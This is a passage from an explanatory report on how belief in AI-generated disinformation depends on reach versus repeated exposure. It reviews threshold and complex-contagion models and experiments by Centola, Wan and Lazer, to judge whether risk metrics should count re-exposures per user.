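# Reach or repeated exposure: what drives belief in AI-generated disinformation, and how risk metrics should count exposures

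## What is counted when a false claim spreads?

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading content made with generative AI and spread to deceive people. It includes forged videos, invented news articles and comments from people who do not exist. Both states and private groups run such campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, describes two, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators used fake journalists and a front think tank to push geopolitical messages.

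To judge how dangerous a disinformation campaign is, people need to measure how far its claims have spread, and they usually use an audience figure. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a study of the harm such content can do, lists 11 items that feed conspiracy theories and describes some of them as "viewed millions of times". That figure doesn't show how many different people viewed them, which matters a good deal if people come to believe false claims mainly through repeated exposure.

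### Reach, impressions and frequency

An exposure is one occasion on which one person sees a claim, whatever its wording and whichever account it comes from. Reach is the number of different people exposed at least once. Impressions are the total number of exposures, including repeats. Frequency, or re-exposure per user, is impressions divided by reach. These terms come from advertising, and IAB's *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), a guide from the online advertising trade body, gives the same formula for frequency. Advertisers care about frequency because it distinguishes wide coverage from heavy repetition within a small group.

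Suppose a fabricated story collects 9 million impressions. Its reach could be 9 million people who each saw it once, a frequency of one, or 1 million people who each saw it nine times, a frequency of nine. A view counter shows 9 million in both cases. *About view counts*, a page from the social network X, explains that someone who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views. The same page wrongly tells users that the counter shows a post's "reach".

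The same ambiguity exists in real campaigns. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that uses AI voiceovers to praise China, gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, according to *Cheap Tricks*, a survey of AI-assisted campaigns for the analysis firm Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). It could be that 120 million people watched one video each, or that only the subscribers watched, each seeing about 164 of the network's more than 4,500 videos. Both extremes are unlikely, but the public numbers don't rule out either one.

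A view counter also covers only one post, even when the same claim appears in many. If a campaign puts the same story into forty posts, a person who sees them all adds one view to each counter, and outsiders can't distinguish this from forty people seeing one post each. Platforms could separate the two cases because they know who has logged in. IAB notes that social networks can remove duplicates across a user's devices, though only within their own services, and that outsiders learn little about how they do it.

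Frequency can also mislead, because it is an average. If 900,000 people see the story once and 100,000 people see it 81 times, impressions are still 9 million and frequency is still nine, although nobody saw the story nine times. Frequency also doesn't show how many people saw the story, so a frequency of nine could describe a village or a country. Advertisers partly address these problems by measuring effective reach, the number of people who had at least some chosen minimum of exposures.

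### Believing, sharing and acting

Exposure to a false claim can lead a person to believe it, share it, or act on it, and discussions of disinformation often conflate these three effects. Belief uptake is an increase in how true a person thinks a claim is. The increase can be small and can happen without any visible sign.

Willingness to share a claim can differ widely from belief in it. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 news headlines, half of them false. They randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 5.9 points more likely to consider sharing them. Among Republicans, 15.7% rated a false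 headline about the arrest of hundreds of migrants with suicide vests as accurate, while 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. In a later experiment in the same series, the team estimated that mistaken belief explained about a third of people's willingness to share false headlines, and inattention to accuracy about half.

Counting the people who say they would share a claim can also overstate how many do. *Who shares fake news on social media*, a study of false claims about vaccines and infertility in sub-Saharan Africa, gave respondents an article and then the chance to post it on Facebook. While 52.1% said they would post it, only 13.8% did.

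Beliefs also predict behaviour only weakly. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between the two, so beliefs account for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The correlation is 0.30 for beliefs about consequences, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", and 0.12 for beliefs that something exists, including conspiracy theories. A rumour about side effects may therefore change behaviour more than a rumour about a secret plot, even if the same number of people believe each.

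Different research traditions measure different effects:

- Psychologists who study the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, ask people for truth ratings. They measure belief.
- Researchers who follow posts through social networks record shares. They have little choice, since, as *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out, platform data do not readily show whether anyone thought a post was accurate.
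- Contagion theorists model "adoption", an abstract switch from one state to another that could stand for any of the three effects.
- Some field experiments measure action. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tracked voter turnout after an eight-month advertising programme in five US states.

Evidence on action is scarce. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites a systematic review in which few studies of health misinformation measured real-world behaviour directly. Much of the literature measures intentions instead, which fall between belief and action. A finding about one of these effects may therefore not hold for another. For example, people who share a rumour only after several friends have shared it may not need to hear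 it from several friends before they believe it.

Some campaigns aim at none of these effects. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. The Clemson University researchers they interviewed followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. A measure of belief uptake would miss an operation's success in changing what people talk about.

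### The response curve

Whether reach or frequency matters more depends on how a person's response changes with the number of exposures. The response curve, *f*(*n*), gives the effect of *n* exposures on one person, for instance the added chance that the person believes the claim.

If each repeat adds the same amount to belief, nine exposures have nine times the effect of one. It then makes no difference whether the 9 million impressions go to 9 million people or to 1 million, and impressions alone would be a good metric. If each repeat adds less than the one before, an impression helps the campaign more when it goes to somebody new, so reach matters more. The remaining possibility is that exposures have little effect until a person passes a threshold, say at the fifth exposure. Then 9 million people who see the story once are barely affected, while 1 million who see it nine times may come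 to believe it. In general, *n* exposures for one person have more effect than one exposure each for *n* people only when *f*(*n*) is greater than *n* × *f*(1), where *f*(*n*) is the effect of *n* exposures on one person's belief.

Estimates of mass influence often rest on the unstated assumption that every view has the same effect. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook content about COVID-19 vaccines. According to MIT Sloan's 2024 summary, they found that misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged falsehoods, but far more people saw them. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from the health news service CIDRAP, reports that the researchers weighted each link's persuasive effect by its number of views. By that estimate, the unflagged posts lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage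 points per user, against 0.05 for the flagged ones. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general case for including audience size in such estimates. But weighting by views counts one person's tenth view the same as another person's first. The effects of repeat and first views would have to differ very sharply to erase a 46-fold gap, so the finding probably holds, though closer comparisons might not.

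Contagion theory distinguishes two ways exposures can combine. According to *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a single interaction is enough for simple contagion, while complex contagion takes reinforcement from multiple peers. In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance of causing adoption, much as each contact with a sick person carries the same risk of infection. In complex contagion, exposure to several different adopters raises the chance that a further exposure causes adoption. For example, someone may not join a protest when one friend does, but join once four have.

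Under simple contagion, each further exposure adds less to the chance that a person adopts a claim. If each exposure has chance *p* of causing adoption, *n* exposures give a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, nine exposures give 8.6%, close to the 9% of a straight-line response. When *p* is 30%, they give 96%, and most of the later exposures fall on people who have already adopted the claim. Simple contagion therefore favours reach over repetition, slightly when a claim is weak and heavily when it is strong.

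Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, built a model that contains both kinds of contagion. If two exposures are more than twice as likely to cause adoption as one, a small outbreak can die out where a somewhat larger one would have taken hold. Otherwise, the contagion behaves like an ordinary epidemic. They add that little can be concluded about how a given contagion will behave without measuring the probability of adoption after one exposure and after two.

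The effect of repeated exposure may well differ between belief and sharing. According to a survey of deception research in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most repetition experiments test a single repeat. Where researchers varied the number, perceived truth rose most at the second exposure and by less with each further one. For sharing, *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) followed election rumours on Truth Social and found that the proportion of users who had shared a rumour kept climbing with more exposures, with no early plateau. This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it may seem, because the curve is cumulative and would climb even if every exposure carried the same small chance of sharing. Users with many exposures may also differ from the rest to begin with.

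### Why generative AI raises the question

People used to have to write each new version of a claim and run each fake account themselves. Generative AI makes repeats, paraphrases and extra personas easy to produce, so an operator can now try to show the same people the same claim from many apparent sources. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one adversary could run thousands of AI personas that keep stable identities, vary their tone and coordinate on a shared goal. Readers would then see a "chorus of seemingly independent voices" and mistake it for a real consensus. The operator would be faking the multiple adopters that complex contagion needs.

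This is partly a forecast, and a conditional one. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found in November 2025 that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but the content stayed crude and few real users engaged with it. By October 2026, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) described generative AI as able to raise quality as well as quantity, though whether the campaigns change public opinion remained an open question.

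### The proposal

A risk metric is a number that a platform, an AI developer or a regulator uses to decide how seriously to take a threat. The proposal under test is that risk metrics for AI-generated disinformation should count re-exposure per user rather than total reach. The argument is that adopting a false belief is a complex contagion, which needs reinforcement, so a campaign that reaches the same people repeatedly is more dangerous than one that shows its claim once to more people.

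This is right only if belief uptake follows a threshold-like curve over the number of exposures people actually get. If hardly anyone sees a claim more than three times, a threshold at the twentieth exposure would be a poor reason to count repeats.

Counting re-exposures also assumes that repetition alone provides the reinforcement. Nine posts from one account and one post from each of nine accounts both give a reader nine exposures, but complex contagion strictly refers to reinforcement from different adopters. If the nine accounts have more effect, risk metrics should count apparent sources, meaning accounts or outlets that look independent to the reader. Re-exposure is at best a proxy for that count.

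Finally, repeated exposure has to reach people whose minds it can change. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign relied on human operators, and a null result can have many causes. Still, a metric based only on re-exposure would have ranked the campaign as a serious threat, because a small group saw its content repeatedly.

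## What do threshold models predict about reach and reinforcement?

The case for counting re-exposures rests on complex contagion, which grew out of threshold models where each person acts once enough others have acted. These models predict that reinforcement can matter more than reach, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

### From riots to networks

To explain how crowds behave, the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does (*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, 1978). He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of zero and will break a window unprompted, another has a threshold of one, another two, and so on up to 99. After the first person breaks a window, the person with threshold one joins in, then the person with threshold two, and so on until all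 100 riot.

If a second person with threshold two replaces the person with threshold one, nobody follows the instigator and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical but behave very differently, so a crowd's behaviour is a poor guide to how willing its typical member was to riot. Likewise, a false claim that stops spreading in one community might have spread widely in another whose members were, on average, no more credulous.

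Granovetter listed rumours among the uses of his model. He suggested that some people may need to hear a rumour from more than one person before they believe it enough to spread it.

In Granovetter's crowd, everyone can see everyone else. In 2002, Duncan Watts moved the idea onto a network, where people respond only to their own contacts and a threshold is the fraction of those contacts who must adopt before a person does. *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes the three kinds of people in this model: innovators adopt spontaneously, "vulnerable" people adopt after one contact has, and "stable" people need more than one. If everyone's threshold is 20%, someone with four contacts is vulnerable, because one contact is 25% of them, while someone with ten is stable and needs two.

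In this model, a few adopters can set off a very large cascade only when people have neither too few contacts nor too many. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains that a very sparse network has no large connected part for the behaviour to cross, while in a very dense one few people ever pass their threshold. Between those limits, the behaviour first spreads through vulnerable people, who each need only one adopting contact, so wider reach can increase its spread even in a threshold model.

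### What redundant ties do

Granovetter's best-known work, an article on the strength of weak ties (Granovetter, 1973), also favoured reach. In Granovetter's example, people tell a rumour to all their close friends, who then do likewise. Many people hear it a second and third time, because close friends tend to have friends in common. These links are redundant ties, which bring a person the same information from several contacts who also know each other. Acquaintances are more likely to move in different circles, so a rumour that passes through them reaches more people.

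Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that Granovetter's reasoning fails for behaviour that people adopt only after several others have. In such cases, people are persuaded by the second and third tellings, which Granovetter treated as slowing the rumour's spread. A "long tie", a link between people with few or no contacts in common, is then much less useful because it delivers only one telling.

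In an example network, ten people numbered 1 to 10 form a circle, and each is linked to the two nearest people on each side, so everyone has four contacts. Persons 1 and 2 start a behaviour, and everyone else adopts it once two of their contacts have.

- In round one, persons 3 and 10 adopt, because both have links to 1 and 2.
- In round two, persons 4 and 9 have two adopting contacts each, so they adopt.
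- Persons 5 and 8 follow in round three, and persons 6 and 7 in round four. Everybody has now adopted.

Now suppose each person still has four contacts, but the links are random. Person 1 might be linked to 2, 4, 6 and 9, and person 2 to 1, 5, 7 and 10. Six people then have one adopting contact each and nobody has two, so the behaviour does not spread.

The two starters produce six exposures in both networks. In the circle, those exposures reach four people, two of them twice, so reach is four and frequency is 1.5. In the random network, reach is six and frequency is one. If one adopting contact were enough, the random network would gain six adopters in the first round and the circle four. With a threshold of two, the random network gains none and the circle gains two.

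The two starters in this random network share no contact, but random links among ten people would give them one about four times in five. Among 1,000 people with four contacts each, the chance is about 1%, so the behaviour would tend to stop in a large network.

Adding one long tie across a big circle doesn't help either, because the person at the far end still has only one adopting contact. Centola and Macy calculated that a behaviour with a threshold of two needs three links to spread across the circle. Two links convert the first person on the far side, and the third goes to that person's neighbour, who then has two adopting contacts. For a threshold of *a*, the number of links is *a*(*a* + 1)/2, so a threshold of four needs ten. Random links seldom connect the same two neighbourhoods that many times. If they replace local links, they also remove some of the overlapping ties that let the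 behaviour spread around the circle.

Even in this model, long ties can speed up spread. Centola and Macy simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each and gradually replaced local links with random ones. A behaviour with a threshold above one but still low spread no faster with a few random links, spread faster with a moderate number, and failed to spread once the random share passed a critical point. It spread fastest in networks with plenty of local overlap and some long ties.

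### Does believing a claim need reinforcement?

Whether any of this applies to disinformation depends on why people would need several sources in the first place. Centola and Macy give four reasons, mostly with costly, risky or controversial behaviour in mind:

- Some behaviour pays off more when others take part, as a strike does. They call this strategic complementarity. It hardly applies to belief, since believing a claim doesn't become cheaper when others believe it too.
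- People want to know that a behaviour is legitimate before they risk disapproval. This could well matter for sharing a contested claim in front of friends. It matters less for quietly believing one.
- Excitement builds when people gather, which the authors call emotional contagion. An angry crowd might make a rumour more gripping, but their examples are mostly of collective action.
- Confirmation makes a story more credible. If several people tell the same surprising story, it seems less likely that one of them made it up.

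Only credibility applies directly to private belief, but Centola and Macy describe people who wait for confirmation before they report a story to others, so their account combines believing with retelling. Credibility also depends on the sources seeming independent. Two friends who forward the same article have not independently confirmed it, though a reader may not notice.

Centola and Macy do not treat every rumour as a complex contagion. They mention rumours that spread on first hearing, and *Complex contagions*, a later handbook chapter by Centola, puts gossip in the same class as measles, which can spread through a single contact. Their examples suggest that a bizarre or surprising story needs more confirmation than a familiar one. If so, re-exposure could matter for a claim about a secret plot but hardly at all for a plausible lie about a politician's expenses. A single rule for all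 AI-generated disinformation would then be wrong for some of it.

It also matters whether a threshold is a number of people or a share of someone's contacts. For many behaviours, contacts who have not adopted count against adoption, so people wait until a sizeable share of their contacts have adopted. Centola and Macy suggest that urban legends may be different, because a legend's credibility may depend only on how many people have told it, regardless of how many others have never mentioned it. Centola makes the same point about rumours in the handbook chapter.

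Whether the threshold is a number or a fraction makes a large difference to anyone running fake accounts. Suppose an ordinary user follows 400 accounts. If the threshold is two accounts, two fake personas are enough, but if it is 25% of the accounts followed, the operator needs 100. Counting exposures or sources without considering the size of the user's network therefore makes sense only for numerical thresholds.

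### Repeated chances and social reinforcement

As with the Truth Social rumours, adoption can rise with exposure even if nobody has a threshold. If each exposure has a constant 10% chance of causing adoption, the chance of adoption after two exposures is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%.

With social reinforcement, the chance per exposure itself goes up. The table compares a constant 10% chance with one that is 10% for the first source and 20% for each additional source.

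| Exposures, each from a different source | Adopted, with a constant 10% chance | Adopted, with 10% for the first source and 20% for each further one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 28% |
| 3 | 27% | 42% |
| 4 | 34% | 54% |

Both columns rise throughout, so researchers can't tell from a rising curve alone which process produced it. They have to look at how many of the people who have not yet adopted do so at the next exposure. In both cases, 90 out of 100 people have not adopted after the first exposure. The second exposure converts nine of them if the chance is constant and 18 if there is reinforcement.

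Differences between people complicate this test. If half the population has a 20% chance of being persuaded at every exposure and the other half can't be persuaded at all, the first exposure converts 10 people out of 100. The second converts eight of the remaining 90, or 8.9%, because some of the persuadable people have already been converted. Exposures seem to become less effective even though nobody's response has changed. This apparent decline could hide weak reinforcement.

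Both columns also assume that each exposure comes from a new source. Centola and Macy define complex contagion by the number of sources, regardless of how many exposures each one provides, and *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) keeps this definition.

Counting exposures without recording their sources can hide a large difference in how many people are converted. Suppose each exposure has a 1% chance of converting a reader who has heard from only one source, and a 3% chance starting with the first exposure to a second source. With the same frequency of nine exposures per reader, nine posts from one account convert 8.6% of readers, while one post from each of nine accounts converts about 22%.

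### How strong must reinforcement be?

In early threshold models, adoption was impossible below the threshold and, in most versions, certain above it. People are less predictable. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses one probability of adoption below the threshold and another above it, and varies both across their whole range.

In their model, each exposure to an adopting contact gives a person some chance of adopting. That chance depends on *c*, the number of different adopting contacts the person has been exposed to so far:

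- If *c* is zero, the person can't adopt.
- If *c* is at least one but below the threshold *i*, each exposure has a chance *p*<sub>1</sub> of causing adoption.
- Once *c* reaches *i*, the chance rises to *p*<sub>2</sub>.

The contagion is simple when *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are equal. When *p*<sub>1</sub> is zero and *p*<sub>2</sub> is one, it has the all-or-nothing threshold of the ten-person circle. Between these extremes, it is a complex contagion in which reinforcement helps but isn't necessary.

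Two other parameters are the degree *k*, which is the number of contacts each person has, and the time of influence *T*, which is the number of time steps during which an adopter keeps exposing contacts. *T* is short for a post that drops out of view within hours and long for a changed profile picture. An adopter who stays active gives each contact more chances to adopt but still counts as only one source.

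Wan and colleagues simulated each combination 100 times on a clustered network (a ring like the one above) and 100 times on random networks with the same number of people and contacts. Each run began with *i* adopters, one chosen at random and the rest from among that person's contacts.

For random networks, they also derived a simple condition for spread. An adopter has *k* contacts, and one of them has normally adopted already, having passed the behaviour on. That leaves *k* − 1 people to convert. Hardly any of them know a second adopter, since random links seldom overlap, so each exposure works with chance *p*<sub>1</sub>. Over *T* steps, the chance of converting a given contact is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*T*</sup>. The behaviour keeps going if each adopter converts at least one other person on average:

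(*k* − 1) × [1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*T*</sup>] ≥ 1

Solving for *p*<sub>1</sub> gives the smallest chance that sustains the spread:

*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>∗</sup> = 1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))<sup>1/*T*</sup>

With ten contacts and one step of influence, *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>∗</sup> is 1/9, or about 11%. With five steps it falls to 2.3%. With 100 contacts and five steps, it is only 0.2%. So when people have many contacts and posts stay visible, even a very unpersuasive claim can spread by single exposures. The reinforced chance *p*<sub>2</sub> doesn't appear in the formula at all. (On a real platform, only some contacts see any given post, which makes the effective number of contacts smaller.)

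On a clustered network, an adopter's contacts overlap heavily with those of other adopters. A behaviour can therefore survive there through a high *p*<sub>2</sub> even when *p*<sub>1</sub> is close to zero. Comparing the two kinds of network gives four regions:

| Region | Chance below the threshold (*p*<sub>1</sub>) | Chance from the threshold on (*p*<sub>2</sub>) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
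| 1 | Low | High | The behaviour spreads further on the clustered network |
| 2 | Above *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>∗</sup> | Too low to sustain spread through overlapping links | It spreads further on the random network |
| 3 | High enough for both networks | High enough for both networks | It spreads fully on both, and faster on the random one |
| 4 | Low | Low | It hardly spreads on either |

In one example, each person has eight contacts, a threshold of two and one step of influence. A behaviour with a 1% chance of adoption below the threshold and certain adoption above it belongs in region 1, and it stops spreading if half the links become random. A behaviour with a 20% chance below the threshold and a 25% chance above it belongs in region 2, although it too benefits from reinforcement.

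Only Region 1 supports counting repeats, and it is small, covering at most 22% of the parameter space. In this region, spread in the clustered network reached at least five percentage points more of the population than in the random one. The region was largest when people had ten contacts, influence lasted one step and the threshold was two. It shrank with higher thresholds and longer influence, and also with more contacts, except in networks where people had very few.

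Wan and colleagues also looked for the weakest reinforcement that gave clustering a five-point lead. The smallest ratio of *p*<sub>2</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub> was 1.90, so exposures from the second source onward had to be nearly twice as effective as one from the first. They add that empirical studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. Even a ratio of two is not always enough. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%, a behaviour dies out on both networks when each person has eight contacts and one step of influence.

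The 22% figure is a share of all possible pairs of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each counted equally, and nobody knows how real claims are distributed over those pairs. If most false claims almost never convince anyone at first sight but become compelling after a second source, most of them could be in region 1. The ratio of 1.9 is more useful because researchers can compare it with measured adoption rates.

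The shape of the clustered network also matters. Region 1 was larger on a two-dimensional grid, where a behaviour has more ways around people who don't adopt it, than on a ring. Some behaviours near the boundaries between regions spread furthest on networks that mixed local and random links, as real social networks do. Letting individual responses vary changed the results only slightly.

#### Direct persuasion has a lower bar

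This result differs from the test in the previous section, which compared *n* exposures for one person with one exposure for each of *n* people. Suppose the threshold is two. Two exposures from different sources then have a 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) chance of converting one person, while one exposure for each of two people converts 2*p*<sub>1</sub> of them on average. Concentrating the exposures converts more people on average whenever *p*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>). If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 10%, *p*<sub>2</sub> only has to be just over 11%, far less than the near-doubling that Wan and colleagues found.

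The most likely explanation for the difference is onward spread, since every adopter in the network model exposes others. Adopters scattered over a random network have contacts who haven't been exposed yet, while those on a ring share contacts, most of whom already have been. Reach therefore has a second benefit beyond the people it persuades directly.

This suggests that the right metric depends on how a campaign spreads its claim. If an operator's own accounts deliver nearly all the exposures and readers seldom pass the claim on, modest reinforcement from several apparent sources could be enough to make concentrating exposures on fewer people more dangerous than reaching more people. If the operator relies on readers to spread the claim, reinforcement has to be much stronger before it outweighs reach.

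Both calculations ignore the time between exposures. Wan and colleagues count different adopting contacts from the start of each simulation, so a source keeps counting however long ago the contact occurred. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) summarises other contagion models, in which exposures add up only over a window of recent contacts. In such a model, two sources may reinforce each other if they appear in one evening but not if they appear a year apart. A count of re-exposures would need a time limit to reflect this.

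### Why a little chance adoption favours long ties

In the ten-person example, the behaviour stopped spreading in the random network because nobody could ever adopt after hearing from only one person. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) showed in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that much depends on making this rule absolute. They kept a threshold of two but gave people with a single adopting contact a small chance, *q*, of adopting in each round.

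They compared a large ring like the one above with a network in which people keep only the link to the next person on each side and have, on average, two random links. Without chance adoption, the behaviour crosses the whole ring and fails to take over the partly random network. With chance adoption, it spreads on the partly random network in two stages:

1. The behaviour creeps along the circle through occasional single-contact adoptions, forming a growing stretch of adopters.
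2. Each adopter in the stretch has a few random links to distant people. Once the stretch is long enough, two of those links probably lead to the same distant person, who then has two adopting contacts and starts a new stretch elsewhere.

The stretch doesn't have to be very long, because the number of pairs of links grows with the square of its length. For the same reason, a fairly small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday. In a network of *n* people, a stretch of roughly √*n* adopters is enough, which is about 1,000 for a million people.

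Eckles and colleagues proved that the time to full spread on the partly random network is at most about √*n*/*q*, ignoring a constant and a very slowly growing term. On the intact ring, it grows in proportion to *n*. Long ties therefore speed up spread in large networks when *q* is well above 1/√*n*, which is 0.1% for a million people. Higher thresholds require more chance adoption, and the corresponding figure for a threshold of three is about 1%.

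The team also simulated this process on real social networks rather than circles, including 175 Chinese villages and 40 US college networks on Facebook, with a 5% chance of adopting after one contact. Again, adding random links sped up the spread more than adding links between people who already had a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more random links sped it up more than adding 25% more links between people with a shared contact. Random links still had the larger effect when the chance of adopting after one contact was only 0.1%.

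This is a serious problem for any argument that reach matters little because people respond to reinforcement. Some people will believe or share almost any claim the first time they see it. Eckles and colleagues note that even the studies that support complex contagion find a substantial chance of adoption after one contact.

Still, their result depends on people mostly keeping the behaviour once they adopt it. If people near the edge of a stretch keep dropping it, the stretch can't grow. The proof allows people to change back, but only rarely, well under 0.1% of the time per round in a network of a million. Centola and Macy had also tried a version with chance adoption, in which people reconsidered at every step and could easily drop the behaviour again. They found that random links still hindered the spread.

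For disinformation, the answer depends partly on how quickly belief fades. A person who half-believes a rumour on Monday and forgets it by Friday is more like the people in Centola and Macy's version. Repeated exposure might then matter because it sustains a belief, even if it isn't needed to create one.

Wan and colleagues' model leads to a compatible conclusion. When adopters stay influential for the whole simulation, clustering has the advantage only if *p*<sub>1</sub> is practically zero. The AI agents in a recent experiment met this condition on *p*<sub>1</sub>. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, agents never adopted without reinforcement and always adopted with it. The behaviour reached 67% of the population on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. The paper notes that this advantage isn't universal and that its agents happen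 to meet the conditions for it.

### A threshold model of fake news

Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, applied complex contagion to false news. He asked whether an echo chamber, a close-knit group of like-minded users, helps a false story reach everyone else.

Törnberg simulated networks of 100 people with about eight contacts each and placed 20 of them in a cluster. He then replaced a share of the cluster's outside links with links inside it. Each story began with one random member of the cluster and all of that person's contacts. Everyone else adopted it once the fraction of their contacts who had adopted it exceeded a threshold. He counted a story as viral if more than half the network adopted it, and ran each setting 1,000 times.

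With a threshold of 0.27, a person with eight contacts adopts a story only after at least three of them have. About 65% of stories went viral at this threshold on a fully random network, and more than 85% did when about 60% of the cluster's outside links were redirected inward. When more than about 70% were redirected, the share of stories going viral fell quickly, probably because too few links remained to carry them out of the cluster. The cluster helped stories spread even when its members were no more credulous than anyone else, and lowering their thresholds increased this effect up to a point.

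In successful runs, the story usually filled the cluster first and then spread to the rest of the network. Törnberg concluded that echo chambers give a story its initial momentum. He found a similar pattern on networks based on retweets between politicians in several countries. If this is right, heavy re-exposure within a small community could be an early warning of wide reach, and a metric based only on current reach would miss it.

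The simulation can't show that false news needs reinforcement, because Törnberg assumed it. His reason was that people may dismiss one contact who claims vaccines cause autism, but take the claim more seriously when a large part of their network makes it. That is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it. The thresholds were also strict, meaning that nobody below them adopted by chance. Wan and colleagues and Eckles and colleagues both found that strict thresholds favour clustering the most.

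Other modeling choices limit how far the results apply to a risk metric. Every story began inside the cluster, but Törnberg cites earlier mathematical work in which clusters hinder contagions that start outside them. The starting group of about nine people made up 9% of the network, a share few campaigns could reach on a large platform. The effect was also largest at thresholds where stories spread only some of the time, and nearly vanished where they almost always or almost never spread.

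Finally, a person in the simulation who adopts a story both believes it and passes it on, so the model can't distinguish a community that believes a story from one that only shares it widely. Törnberg cautions that a simulation is not enough to draw firm conclusions about real social media. To apply his result to a real campaign, an analyst would need to know how often people adopt a claim after seeing it from one source, and how much more often after two or three. Only experiments and field data can supply those rates.

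## Is there evidence that people need several sources before they adopt or share?

Good experiments show that a second source sometimes has more effect than the first, but most studied harmless behaviour such as joining a website or redeeming a coupon, and none measured belief in a false claim. Most also counted sources rather than exposures, so they can't directly support a metric that counts re-exposures.

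### A health forum on two kinds of network

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested whether redundant ties help a behaviour spread. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Some joined a clustered network with many redundant ties, and the rest joined a random network with the same number of buddies per person. He ran six such pairs of networks for three weeks, with 98 to 144 people in each network.

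The behaviour was registering for an online health forum that only participants could see. One randomly chosen person in each network sent the first invitations. Whenever somebody registered, each of that person's buddies received an email invitation, so someone with three registered buddies got three emails.

On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and registration spread about four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one. A third email added less, and later ones had no detectable effect. People who had received more emails were also more likely to return to the forum after registering. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email returned, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

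Because Centola assigned people to networks at random, this is strong evidence that redundancy can help. Under simple contagion, the clustered networks would have had no advantage. But a signal from a second buddy always came in a second email, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of another person's endorsement from that of a reminder. Centola also didn't randomise how many emails each person received, which makes the comparison between one email and two less reliable than the comparison between networks.

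The outcome was signing up for a genuine service, which was free and easy but quite different from believing a false claim. Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for harder changes, such as dieting or getting vaccinated. By the same reasoning, they might need less for something as effortless as accepting a plausible story.

### One friend or two

In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) randomised the number of sources. They used a phone network of about 48 million people and counted two people as friends if they had called or texted each other during a three-month period. They encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for mobile data, so that some of these customers' friends had one encouraged friend and others had two. The main analysis covers about 2.5 million of these friends and measures whether each redeemed a coupon within seven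 days.

Only about one in nine encouraged friends redeemed a coupon. The researchers estimated the effect of a friend who did from the differences in adoption that the random encouragement produced. The table shows how many percentage points friends who redeemed a coupon added to a person's chance of redeeming one. The last column shows what two friends would have added if each had acted independently.

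| Time allowed | One adopting friend | Two adopting friends | Two friends acting independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 24 hours | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 48 hours | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 days | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

After a week, two adopting friends had three times the effect that independent influence would predict. The estimate is imprecise (about 2.4 points either way), but even its lower end is well above 2.0. In a simpler regression that ignores the random encouragement, two friends were about 3.8 times as effective as one, still more than double.

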